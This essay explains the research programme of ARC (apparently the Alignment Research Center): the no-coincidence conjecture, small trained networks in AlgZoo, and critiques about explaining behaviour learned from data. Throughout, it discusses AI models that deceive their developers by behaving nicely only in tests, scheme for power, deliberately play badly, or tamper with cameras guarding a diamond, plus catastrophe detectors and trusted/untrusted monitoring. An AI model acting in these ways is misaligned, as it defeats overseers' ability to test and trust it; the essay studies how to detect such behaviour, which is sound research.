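ARC proved a similar principle in a simpler setting. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points each, and any two points in different groups have a 1 in 100 chance of being linked. We then expect about a million triangles, give or take about 2,000. The discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* includes a theorem about large networks of this kind. If a network has vastly more triangles than expected (here, well over ten million), there is always a short piece of advice that lets a program recognise it as unusual without counting the triangles. Other researchers extended the result to polygons. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the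 principle properly and moved on to circuits.

Since then, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, in which V must be wrong about far fewer than 1% of circuits. A researcher at ARC found the stronger conjecture plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the additional assumption. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while, and that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

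ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one can't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. A refutation would be more informative. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and look for a different research direction.

### Coincidences that need no reason

Critics object that most true statements about computations are arbitrary. Suppose a small program is still running after 15,000 steps. It may never stop, and there may be no further explanation for this. One critic suspects that the principle seems true only because mathematicians choose to study unusually well-behaved objects like π.

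ARC replies that we have to count the opportunities a coincidence had to occur. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and ARC doesn't claim that these ten have a reason. It claims a reason only for coincidences that are too unlikely to be explained by the number of opportunities. ARC chose property P because it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect it to occur by luck even once among all circuits of a reasonable size.

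This answers the objection about arbitrary programs, but not the one about mathematicians' taste. Gradient descent doesn't select networks for being interesting to mathematicians, so mathematicians' success in explaining coincidences may be weaker evidence about networks than ARC hopes.

### Separating the reason from the accident

ARC's 100-bit circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs instead of the expected 50%, and it shows how a reason and an accident can combine. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were unrelated, the share of 1s would typically differ from one half by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. By the no-coincidence principle, a difference of 0.01 must therefore have a reason.

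The rough analysis might have treated two parts of the circuit as independent when they share an input bit. For example, assuming independence gives (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 of being true. The true probability is 1/8, because both halves need x₂ and so only three bits have to be 1. The shared bit explains the whole discrepancy.

Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, in which case the missing percentage point is due to chance across only 1,024 cases. The explanation π then includes the fact that only those ten bits matter but not the 49% figure, so the estimating algorithm has to calculate it by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

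Suppose there is only enough time for 512 runs. The algorithm can check half of the cases and assume that the others are split evenly between 0 and 1. The number of 1s among the 512 unchecked cases typically differs from 256 by about 11, so the estimated share is typically off by 11/1,024, or about 0.011. A sampler who doesn't know that 90 of the bits are irrelevant draws 512 random inputs and gets a typical error of 0.5/√512, or about 0.022. These are the typical errors for different numbers of runs, averaged over circuits of this kind:

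| Runs | Mechanistic estimate | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.016 |

With very few runs, the mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling because its default of 50% is already nearly right. With 1,024 runs, it is exact. Sampling comes closest when there is time to run half of the cases, but its squared error is still four times as large. ARC considers this a modest advantage and expects similar situations in other systems, so in general it hopes only to match sampling.

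### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this example to all neural networks. It uses these symbols:

- M is the design of a network and θ its weights.
- The network reads a context c and an input x, which are both random, and outputs a number. For a given c, μ(c) is the average output over all x and σ²(c) is its variance.
- π is an explanation of the network whose length is at most proportional to that of θ.
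- ε is the desired precision. A sampler needs 1/ε² runs to reach it, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to 100 runs.
- G is the estimating algorithm, which reads θ, π, c and ε and outputs an estimate of μ(c).

According to the principle, there is an algorithm G for every design M, and a suitable explanation π for every choice of weights θ, such that G meets three conditions for every ε:

1. G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
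2. Averaged over random contexts c, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling: E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[σ²(c)].
3. G is mechanistic, so it never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

Without the context c, G would have to estimate only one number for each network, and π could simply contain that number. ARC's first attempt at the principle had this flaw. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, and π has room for only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to contain something that helps with most contexts, such as the fact that the output depends on only ten bits of x.

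G doesn't have to be accurate for every c. A context might encode a complicated program, and π can't explain every such program because it has to be the same for all contexts.

ARC limits the length of the explanation, π, partly because it wants to learn π during training, with about as much effort as learning the weights. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object had much more structure than could fit in a description the same size as the object.

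The principle doesn't require π to explain every detail of a network's behaviour. As ε gets smaller, G is allowed more time and can check more of the unstructured details itself. Accidental features of the weights therefore add to G's computing time rather than to the explanation.

### Weights selected for being unlucky

Training complicates this division because it selects weights for their behaviour. Suppose a training program generates a million random networks, each of which behaves like 1,024 coin tosses, and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. A typical network outputs 1 about 50% of the time, but the best of a million will reach about 57.6%. Examining that network alone would not explain the extra 1s, because the reason for them is that the program searched through a million networks.

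G can check all 1,024 cases, but if there were far too many to check, it would miss such a surplus unless it was described in π. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm observes the training and writes π along the way. This algorithm may take only about as long as the training. In our example, it would observe the search and could record in π that the weights were selected for an unusually high output.

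G can't verify this note, so it has to assume the note is correct. ARC accepts this because the second version already requires G to be accurate on average over training runs, whether or not G can check the explanation. Without the note, G might need longer by a factor of the number of weights, which would be impractically long for a network with a trillion weights.

The rule about accidents then needs to change so that an explanation leaves out accidents that merely happened but includes those that training selected for. This makes "we searched until we found one" a legitimate reason, which agrees with surprise accounting even though it may seem like cheating. A one-in-a-million fluctuation carries about 20 bits of surprise, and choosing one network out of a million accounts for the same 20 bits.

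Cryptography provides another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, its behaviour would still have a reason, but examining the weights would not reveal it. ARC's Winer therefore thinks that robust methods will have to record new structure as training adds it. Matolcsi points out that a company may develop its new models from an old one whose training nobody recorded, in which case ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

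### The value of a queen

As long as ARC counted the value of a queen in chess as an empirical regularity, it was hard to answer Matolcsi's worry that a model's good behaviour could count as one too.

In 2026 ARC told him that it had given up this view. It now holds that, given a chess program and a particular opponent, one should be able to derive how much losing its queen reduces the program's chance of winning. It also holds that this derivation should be more accurate than an estimate from playing a number of games.

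In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano says that predicting who wins requires an explanation of both players. If a player is a neural network, gradient descent would have to find the explanation. If it is a hand-written program, people would have to write the explanation too, which he expects to be not much harder than writing the program.

The explanation wouldn't teach anyone chess or contain a statement like "the program is trying to win". But if the program deliberately plays badly in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning should drop in those positions, because the explanation has to include whatever normally makes the program win. Christiano expects a chess program to be as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the unknown input distribution.

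ARC's new position is bolder than its old one and easier to test, because if ARC fails to explain part of a network with a formally defined task, it can no longer call that part an empirical regularity.

Christiano is confident that all computational phenomena have good explanations because of the history of mathematics and physics. People in these fields have often been surprised by a computation, such as a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when they expected 1%. He says that in essentially every case, they eventually understood the computation well enough for their analysis to roughly match the results.

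Christiano is less confident about ARC's other bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People have found and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. He hopes gradient descent, which finds much more complicated behaviour, can also find the explanations. The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for this bet, because some explanations took centuries to find.

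### How would one write down the reason?

ARC doesn't yet know what form π should take. Winer's best guess is that it will be some kind of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, a million random bits are as complex as a million bits can be, even though there is nothing to understand about them except that they are random.

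A related measure, sophistication, corrects for this. We first describe a set of which the object is a typical member, and then specify which member it is. Sophistication is the length of the set's description alone. For the 100-bit circuit, the set could be all functions that depend only on the first ten bits, which takes one sentence to describe. Specifying the right function within the set takes another 1,024 bits, which are the accidental part of the description.

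A short description isn't always useful. AlphaZero has a very short one: the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But getting the weights from it would require repeating the entire training. Winer suggests that the explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

He describes these ideas as half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves structure. He adds that good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

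ARC has made much more progress with random objects. It can estimate how likely a random point is to satisfy many random inequalities at once, or how often a random logical formula is true, at least as efficiently as sampling does. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. But in these problems π is empty, so they don't test whether every surprising pattern has a reason.

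### Very small networks that nobody has explained

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are drawn from a bell curve, so working out each network's accuracy is a purely computational problem that involves no unknown data.

The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has 10 weights. It takes two numbers as input and picks the smaller one, making a mistake about once in 13,000 times. Its decision depends on the sign of a·x₀ − b·x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a and b depend on which of six regions the pair falls into. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the decision is right. In the other two, a and b differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the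 network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. It thinks training may have needed about as many bits of selection to find such good weights, which would leave nothing more to explain. But going through every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

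The next network has 32 weights and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than for the first.

ARC has not yet fully explained a network with 432 weights. The network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one after another and finds the second largest 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. This is useful because the second largest number in a list becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

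Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of its hand-built network. Even its descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and it hasn't worked out how much the errors affect the result. ARC can therefore plausibly explain how the network finds the second-largest number, but it can't derive the 95.3%. Sampling the network 10,000 times estimates that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points.

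ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, so ARC suggests testing it on many versions of the network with slightly altered weights. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

Someone replied that they had already solved the 432-weight network and could calculate its accuracy exactly, as a sum over cases in which two numbers of neighbouring rank are nearly tied. The code is private, and the published description is a summary written by an AI model, so outsiders can't check the claim. The summary also doesn't include a comparison with sampling that uses the same amount of compute, a comparison that ARC's challenge requires.

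## Where should an explanation stop when a pattern comes from the training data?

The accuracy of a network in AlgZoo follows from definitions alone, but much of a language model's behaviour depends on what people happened to write in the text it processes. Matolcsi's critique starts from this difference. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

ARC hoped to find an adequate explanation for any phenomenon observed in a neural network. Matolcsi considers how this would apply to GPT-2's completion of "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason would run from the 2008 election back to the Big Bang, and none of that history is in GPT-2. An explanation of the network therefore has to stop somewhere, most naturally at the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training data.

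Suppose a company tests a model with prompts that ask it to behave nicely, and it always does. We could stop in the same way, by saying that the training data rewarded nice behaviour after such requests and the network picked up the pattern. But a model that wanted power and recognised the tests would also behave nicely in them. We wanted an explanation to find out whether we have that kind of model, and this one fits equally well whether we do or not.

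An explanation therefore has to treat some facts as given and must not treat others that way, but Matolcsi knows of no rule that separates the two kinds. Reliability doesn't separate them, because both patterns hold nearly every time, and neither does origin, because the network acquired both in training.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides ARC's plan into three tasks: defining explanations formally, finding sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC considers the second task the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible. "The training data made it nice", for example, is not a specific enough explanation.

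### Letting a loss function decide

While Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to avoid setting a sharp cutoff for where explanations should stop. A loss function would score explanations, much as the ordinary loss scores a network's outputs, and a program would search for a low-loss explanation while the network was training. The search would use a fixed percentage of the training compute, ideally small enough for developers to accept. Capacity allocation means deciding which facts this compute is used to explain.

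A simple version of such a loss is a weighted sum. Let uᵢ(π) be how much of fact i the explanation π leaves unexplained, and let wᵢ be how important that fact is. The search tries to make

w₁u₁(π) + w₂u₂(π) + w₃u₃(π) + …

as small as it can before the budget runs out. It will tend to deal first with facts that are important and easy to explain. ARC hoped that by the end it would have explained every part of the model's behaviour in which deception could hide.

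For this to work, the language of explanations has to treat "Obama follows Barack" more or less as an axiom, so that the search gains nothing by trying to explain it. But the language must not treat the model's nice behaviour in tests that way. If the model is deceptive, the search should easily find that this behaviour follows from "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice in tests helps it get power", and finding this should lower the loss. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a language and doubted that one was possible even in principle.

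Surprise accounting, ARC's method of counting bits, partly answers this question. Nothing inside GPT-2 makes it less surprising that the name is Obama, so no explanation of the network can lower the total number of bits for that fact. In a deceptive model, two claims about its aims might explain thousands of separate instances of nice behaviour, which would lower the total a great deal. A search for explanations that lower the total should therefore accept the Obama fact as it is and explain the nice behaviour further, without anyone having to specify where to stop. However, finding out whether a fact has a deeper explanation requires searching for one, which takes compute. Many explanations that have nothing to do with safety also lower the total.

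### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi illustrates this with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts in its decisions, but it has no theory that connects them, so an explanation of its behaviour has to mention both. By most standards, the explanation would be better if it derived both facts from gravity.

An apple accelerates towards the ground at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.0027. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so we can calculate the Moon's acceleration from the apple's: 9.8/60² ≈ 0.0027. An explanation that includes the law of gravity therefore needs only one of the two accelerations. Any loss function that favours short explanations is likely to reward finding the law, at least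 if the law helps shorten the explanation of enough other facts to make up for its own length.

But the model never connected the two facts. People knew both for thousands of years before Newton connected them. ARC's hope that explaining a network takes about as much compute as training it makes sense only if the explanation is limited to what training put into the network. If the search is also rewarded for finding connections that training never found, it can take arbitrarily more compute. It might use all its compute rediscovering physics before finding anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi says this would be catastrophic for the plan.

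A large language model has learned many facts of this kind, such as house prices, tides and the spelling of "knight". These all have deeper causes, and someone might be able to work out some of those causes from other things the model has learned.

### What does a model know?

The search for an explanation could stop where the model's own reasons stop. This rule gives the right answer in every case so far. The model has no deeper reason for "Obama", apples or the Moon, so the explanation stops there. A deceptive model does have a reason for being nice in tests, so the explanation has to include it. Matolcsi reports that ARC answered several of his questions in roughly this way, saying that an explanation needs only the information the model has.

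It is hard to say what this means, though. Matolcsi first considers the simpler rule of explaining the model's thinking but not its picture of the world. He doubts that anyone could separate the two. Even if we could, we would sometimes need to explain the picture of the world too. Suppose a model would help with a coup if it saw a certain signal. To estimate how likely it is to help, we need to know how likely the signal is to appear once the model is in use, so we need to explain what the model has learned about its future inputs.

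The simpler rule is also too broad. People have many habits and moods whose causes they don't know, and Matolcsi expects the same of AI systems. Those causes are facts about the model's thinking, so a search that followed the rule could use up its budget on them, just as it could on gravity.

The remaining option is a loss function tied directly to what the model knows, but Matolcsi worries that this makes sense only if we imagine the network as a person. An explanation of AlgZoo's 432-weight network should certainly mention the neuron that keeps a running maximum. But it would be strange to ask whether the network understands why this neuron helps find the second-largest number.

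Experiments on the network's activations could give "know" a more definite meaning. If a model derives the behaviour of apples and the Moon from a common theory, overwriting the activations that represent the theory should change its answers about both. We should be able to change either answer without the other if the model stores the two facts separately. This could show whether a proposed explanation relies on a theory that the model itself doesn't use. However, we can only run the test once we have an explanation to test, and by then the search that found the law of gravity has already used the compute.

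### Does ordinary training already solve the problem?

A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that capacity allocation is less mysterious than it looks, because gradient descent allocates capacity all the time. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on, so it has to learn something more general. It also has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Developers choose the loss function, but training determines which facts the network derives and which it memorises.

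The commenter compared training to Bayesian model selection, which starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities on the data. On this view, the search for explanations only has to copy the trade-offs that training makes, treating a fact as an axiom to the extent that training did. Deceptive alignment, by definition, involves intentional deception, so the deception follows from something else in the model and isn't an axiom. A search that ran properly in parallel with training would therefore not accept it as one.

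Jacob Hilton of ARC has similarly argued elsewhere that someone could once have predicted that an algorithm as simple as gradient descent would never produce anything very complex in a targeted way, and would have been wrong. Since networks develop in small, automatic steps, he thinks we can quite possibly find explanations for them in the same way.

Hilton has also suggested starting with a search for the best explanation of why the model's loss has the value it has, which should favour explanations that cover a lot of the model's behaviour. The search would then adapt this explanation to a particular rare event, much as developers train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it for a task. Matolcsi accepts that this could work in theory, since predicting text does give a model abilities that developers can adapt with little further training. But the first explanation would have to cover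 everything the model can do, which he finds very daunting.

Matolcsi still didn't see how the comparison with training solved the problem. If training is roughly a preference for simple models combined with evidence, he wasn't very surprised in theory that it learns a useful picture of the world, though he was still very surprised that it works in practice. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily prevent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The search for explanations has a harder task than training because it must reliably explain scheming, even though scheming doesn't affect the model's performance and explaining it doesn't make the account of the model simpler. It must also avoid spending its budget on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

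Suppose a model has 10,000 peculiarities that make no difference to its loss, and one of them is a plan to deceive its developers. If the importance wᵢ of a fact depends on how much it affects the loss, the plan gets the same low value as the other 9,999. We could give the plan a higher value only if we already knew which peculiarity it was.

The two sides seem to disagree about what the search would copy from training. A search that recorded everything training builds into the network would include the plan to deceive, but one that recorded only what is needed to account for the loss could miss it. The commenter's argument depends on the more complete record, so the search could save much less compute by leaving things out.

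### Working back from a catastrophe

We can also decide what matters by defining the outcome we fear. Much of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there assumed a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's proposed action and decides whether it would be catastrophic.

ARC assumed a detector that is reliable but far too slow to check every action, because with a fast one we could block the catastrophic actions without needing an explanation. Suppose developers have a strong model U, which they don't trust, and a weaker model T, which they do. U decides on its actions quickly. T may be able to judge those actions correctly, despite being weaker, if it gets a very long time to think about each one. The detector, C, is T with this extra time.

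We can treat U and C as a single program. Given an input x, U proposes an action U(x), and C outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. We want to explain why the average of C(U(x)) over the input distribution is so close to 0. The search would start from C's output, work back through C to the features of the action that determine that output, and continue into U to find what produces those features. If U has a plan to deceive people and cause a catastrophe, the plan affects C's output, so the search should reach it. Most of the information in U about apples and the Moon doesn't affect the output, so the search could ignore it.

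Nobody at ARC had an actual plan for working back through C in this way, and Matolcsi didn't think assuming a detector had brought them much closer to solving capacity allocation. One difficulty is that C may output 0 on every input tried so far, and comparing those inputs would then not show which parts of U could change the output to 1.

The detector is also doubtful. Researchers disagree about how much more capable a model becomes with more time to think. A model that is trustworthy when it thinks briefly also might not stay trustworthy after an enormous amount of thinking and debating with copies of itself. Matolcsi recalls that there was a vague proposal for checking this, but not what it was. ARC mostly hoped to learn something by assuming C existed, and to do without it later.

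C would also have learned from text. Recognising a catastrophic action requires information such as which chemicals are poisonous and what happens when a power grid fails, and C would have learned much of this as brute facts. So an explanation of its verdicts would still have to accept some facts about the data, and we wouldn't learn which ones by starting from the verdict.

### Replacing the data with a generator

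Another commenter asked whether we could avoid facts about the data by making the whole question formal. We would replace real prompts with text from a generator, a network W that takes as input a list z of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the detector C is also a network, the rate of catastrophes is the average of C(U(W(z))) over all z. This is a computational fact, like the accuracy of a network in AlgZoo.

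Matolcsi agreed that this is part of the appeal of catastrophe detectors, but he thought it only moved the problem to the generator, W. W can write realistic prompts only because somebody trained it on real text, so we have to explain why W writes "Obama" after "Barack".

Suppose W writes true sentences about which sport each of the 1,500 athletes in Google DeepMind's study plays, and U predicts the sport correctly every time. If the networks had unrelated tables of athletes and their sports, with three equally likely sports, they would agree on all 1,500 with a probability of 3⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷¹⁶. By the no-coincidence principle, there must be a reason for the agreement. The obvious reason is that both networks learned from text about the same athletes, but this text isn't part of W or U. Someone who had only the weights could explain the agreement by pointing out that both networks contain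 the same table, but would still have to accept the table itself as given.

Matolcsi had also raised the work of explaining W as a separate objection. The commenter replied that if explaining a network adds only a little to the work of training it, the same is true of W, which somebody has to train anyway. Matolcsi accepted that this was not a separate problem. Both agreed that we would still need to know how to explain a network that had learned from real data.

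### Tools, shops and a diamond

Sometimes a model's success depends on things outside the network, even when we know exactly which inputs it receives. Suppose a model solves mathematics problems by writing Python programs and running them. It gets 90% of the problems right, partly because the Python interpreter works. If the model also searches the web or asks people for help, its success depends on what is on the web or how people behave. We can't learn all of this by analysing the weights. ARC concluded that an explanation could at best contain as much information about such things as the model does.

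Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile this with ARC's insistence on explaining the model's real success rate. From the weights, we might be able to explain why the model expects its programs to give correct answers. But if an update introduced a bug into the interpreter, the model might solve only 60% of the problems, although its weights and everything it knew would be the same as before. An explanation limited to what the model knows would still predict 90%. We would have explained what the model believes about its success, and it isn't clear that a model has any such beliefs. (In 2026 ARC answered that one should learn the relevant facts about the environment as well.)

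A similar problem arises when an explanation refers to somebody's goals. For example, we can explain why there will be food in the shop tomorrow by saying that the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to fill the shelves. We don't need to know where they buy the food or how they transport it. ARC calls this a teleological explanation. Matolcsi sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of people and other agents pursuing goals, so he expects formal explanations to contain such steps too.

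ARC's usual test case for dangerous behaviour is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where people can see the diamond only through cameras. Suppose we explain why the cameras show the diamond by saying that a very competent AI has the goal of making them show it. This is true whether the AI keeps thieves out or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras after a thief has taken it. The explanation correctly predicts what we will see, but we can't use it to distinguish honest protection from tampering, which a method for detecting dangerous behaviour has to do.

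This gap hardly matters for the shop, because we would be happy with any ordinary way of getting food onto the shelves, but for the vault we need to know how the AI achieves its goal. The same gap appears if the AI hires guards or designs a second AI to protect the diamond. Saying that the second AI has this goal and is competent again leaves out how it will pursue the goal.

Matolcsi never learned how far ARC would let an explanation rely on goals. In its later reply, ARC agreed that people will be uncertain whether an AI built by another AI is aligned, and added that the AI that built it will be uncertain too. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors, but it hopes to give such an AI the same techniques it wants to give human researchers.

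### Postponing the question

In practice, ARC worked on algorithmic tasks like those in AlgZoo, which involve no real-world data and where it should at least be possible to explain everything.

Matolcsi was somewhat in favour of this as a warm-up exercise, but he feared it would avoid the questions that worried him most. He sometimes compared ARC's agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and another already building the road in New York by discussing what to do with explanations that nobody could yet describe. He said a method that explained several networks with different algorithmic tasks would greatly impress and surprise him, and would give him hope for more realistic cases. Success on a single task would also impress him, but he would want to see the details before becoming much more optimistic.

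A researcher at ARC replied in the comments that empirical regularities were a "minefield" and among the objections that worried them most. But the researcher personally thought the best case for ARC's work didn't depend on the full plan. In their view, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as completely reverse-engineering them would be.

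Matolcsi answered that this more modest goal didn't avoid the problem. He thought one could perhaps explain algorithmic networks one by one without solving it, but he wasn't very excited about that. A method for arbitrary networks would certainly need a solution, and he strongly suspected that a method for a wide range of algorithmic tasks would need something similar. He asked for an example of a goal that deserved to be called such a framework, would have many applications, and didn't require an answer to the question of empirical regularities.

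After discussing this with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. No realistic application to alignment can avoid the question, if only because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from empirical data. The only exception they had thought of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined input distribution, which they didn't find very compelling. The search would have to explain only what is relevant to the catastrophe, not everything behind the model's loss, which is capacity allocation again. They would also have to hope that purely formal events can be explained without empirical regularities, and restricting the search to such events would make the results less useful.

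The researcher still thought it would be easier to start with formal explanations. Empirical regularities didn't seem a bigger challenge, and the researcher expected them to become much more concrete once there was a working notion of explanation to apply. But the researcher now thought it was worth doing some work on both in parallel. By 2026, ARC thought much of its agenda had changed since Matolcsi's posts, and it now proposes to learn the facts about the data separately and then explain how the network uses them.

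## Can the data be measured and the network explained separately?

Under ARC's 2026 proposal, researchers would learn facts about the input distribution from samples, using ordinary machine learning, then take those facts as given and derive the network's behaviour from its weights. For example, they would measure how often "Obama" follows "Barack" in real text, and derive the probability GPT-2 gives to "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-2's loss on that word depends on both.

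ARC allows us to generalise from a sample of the data, but not from a sample of the network's behaviour. If 3,000 of 10,000 prompts ask for help with homework, we may conclude that about 30% of future prompts will too. But if a model answers all 10,000 prompts safely, we may not conclude that it will answer future prompts safely. To justify this difference, ARC's Michael Winer argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised the network's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in this way. People who want help with homework don't coordinate to produce a particular survey result, but a model that recognises tests can make its results look safe.

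The split also helps with models that use tools, such as the one whose success rate would fall from 90% to 60% if an update broke its Python interpreter. If the interpreter works with probability r, the success rate is 0.6 + 0.3r. We would get 0.6 and 0.3 by analysing the weights together with what we know about the problems, and we would measure r by testing the interpreter. After the update, we would only have to measure r again.

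Christiano treats the split as essential. In *returning to arc*, he gives a 10% chance to a set of ambitious goals. One condition for these goals is that ARC's methods work on models trained on real-world data, with "learning about the environment" kept separate from "testing computational machinery".

### A network that squares its input

In the simplest case Winer describes, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. For example, suppose the variance and the true mean are both 1, the network computes x² for each input x, and we have 100 samples of x. The average of x² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the true average output is 1² + 1 = 2.

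A sampler runs the network on all 100 inputs and averages the outputs. The variance of x² is 6 here, so the average has a mean squared error of 6/100 = 0.060.

Alternatively, we can use the samples only to estimate the mean. If m is the average of the 100 inputs, our estimate of the expected output is m² + 1, which we calculate without running the network on any sample. The error of m has a variance of 1/100, and squaring a number close to 1 roughly doubles its error, so the mean squared error of m² + 1 is about 4/100 = 0.040. A sampler would need about 149 samples to do as well.

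Both errors shrink at the same rate as the number of samples grows, so deriving the output improves the result only by a constant factor. The size of this factor depends on the true mean:

| True mean | Error when averaging the outputs | Error when estimating the mean first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.360 |

The difference is about 0.020 in every row. The average of the squared samples always equals m² plus the variance of the samples around m, so the sampler is also estimating the variance, with a mean squared error of about 0.020. The whole gain comes from already knowing that the variance is 1.

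If we were wrong about the variance, we would do worse than the sampler. Suppose the true variance is 1.5, so the true average output is 2.5. As we collect more samples, m² + 1 will approach 2. With 10,000 samples, our squared error is about 0.25, and the sampler's is about 0.001. We could estimate the variance from the samples too, but m² plus the estimated variance is just the average of the squared samples, which is the sampler's answer.

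With other networks, some of the gain remains. Suppose the network outputs 1 if x is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise. If x follows a bell curve with a mean and variance of 1, it exceeds 4 in about 0.135% of cases, so 100 samples will usually contain no such case. The sampler's typical error is 0.37 percentage points. Fitting a bell curve to the samples, with both its mean and its variance estimated, reduces the typical error to about 0.1 points. But this relies on the shape of the curve in a region where we may have no samples. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, exceeds 4 in about 0.7% of cases with the same mean and variance, five times as often as the bell curve.

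So the assumed family of distributions has to be right, and nobody knows the right family for text. One family Winer suggests consists of the distributions produced by passing bell-curve noise through a diffusion model, a kind of generator widely used for images, with a given depth and random parameters. In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano accepts that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses that generalise well, but he wants to avoid relying on how an agent generalises.

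This proposal reuses the generator W, which a commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested as a replacement for real prompts. Matolcsi objected that somebody would have to explain W. Under the new proposal nobody has to, because W is a measurement of the world and only has to be accurate. However, gradient descent also optimised W's parameters. Winer's argument applies to the people who wrote the text, and it applies to a network that imitates them only if training purely to predict text doesn't make the network misleading.

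### Why simple facts come first

Matolcsi's dilemma was that if "Obama follows Barack" can be accepted without an explanation, "the model behaves nicely in tests" might be too. ARC now answers that it doesn't need to draw a line between the two, because it prefers simpler facts. A tiny part of a model's parameters can represent the fact about Obama, while the claim that a model M always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as M itself.

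One could still try to explain M's good behaviour as a fact about the data, by claiming that the prompts were drawn at random but every prompt on which M would have misbehaved was thrown away. Given this claim, M's good behaviour needs no further explanation. ARC accepts that the claim could be true, but says that no Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt it, because stating it requires a description of M.

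We can check this by counting bits. If the supposed filter removes 1% of prompts, each remaining prompt becomes slightly more probable, which saves log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits per prompt. If describing M takes a trillion bits, the savings exceed the length of that description only after about 70 trillion prompts.

But the people explaining M already have its weights. If they can refer to M without counting the bits needed to describe it, "filtered by M" might take 20 bits, and it saves more than that after about 1,400 prompts. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated markets, where someone who sees only the prices has a lot to learn, but someone who also has the simulator's code may have much less. ARC's argument therefore works only if we measure simplicity without access to M, for example by finishing the description of the data before anyone looks at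 the weights.

ARC's plan may not fully separate measuring the data from explaining the network. ARC wants to learn roughly the same facts about the data that M learned, and expects them to correspond very loosely to a subset of M's parameters. It also intends to learn them by predicting "various intermediate quantities" rather than the data directly. If those quantities come from inside M, the description of the data can refer to M.

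The filter can save bits only if the data contains no prompts that would make M misbehave. In that case the claim describes the dataset accurately, but it would make the estimated rate of misbehaviour zero by definition. We want to estimate the rate for the prompts M will receive in use, where nobody has removed the ones that make it misbehave.

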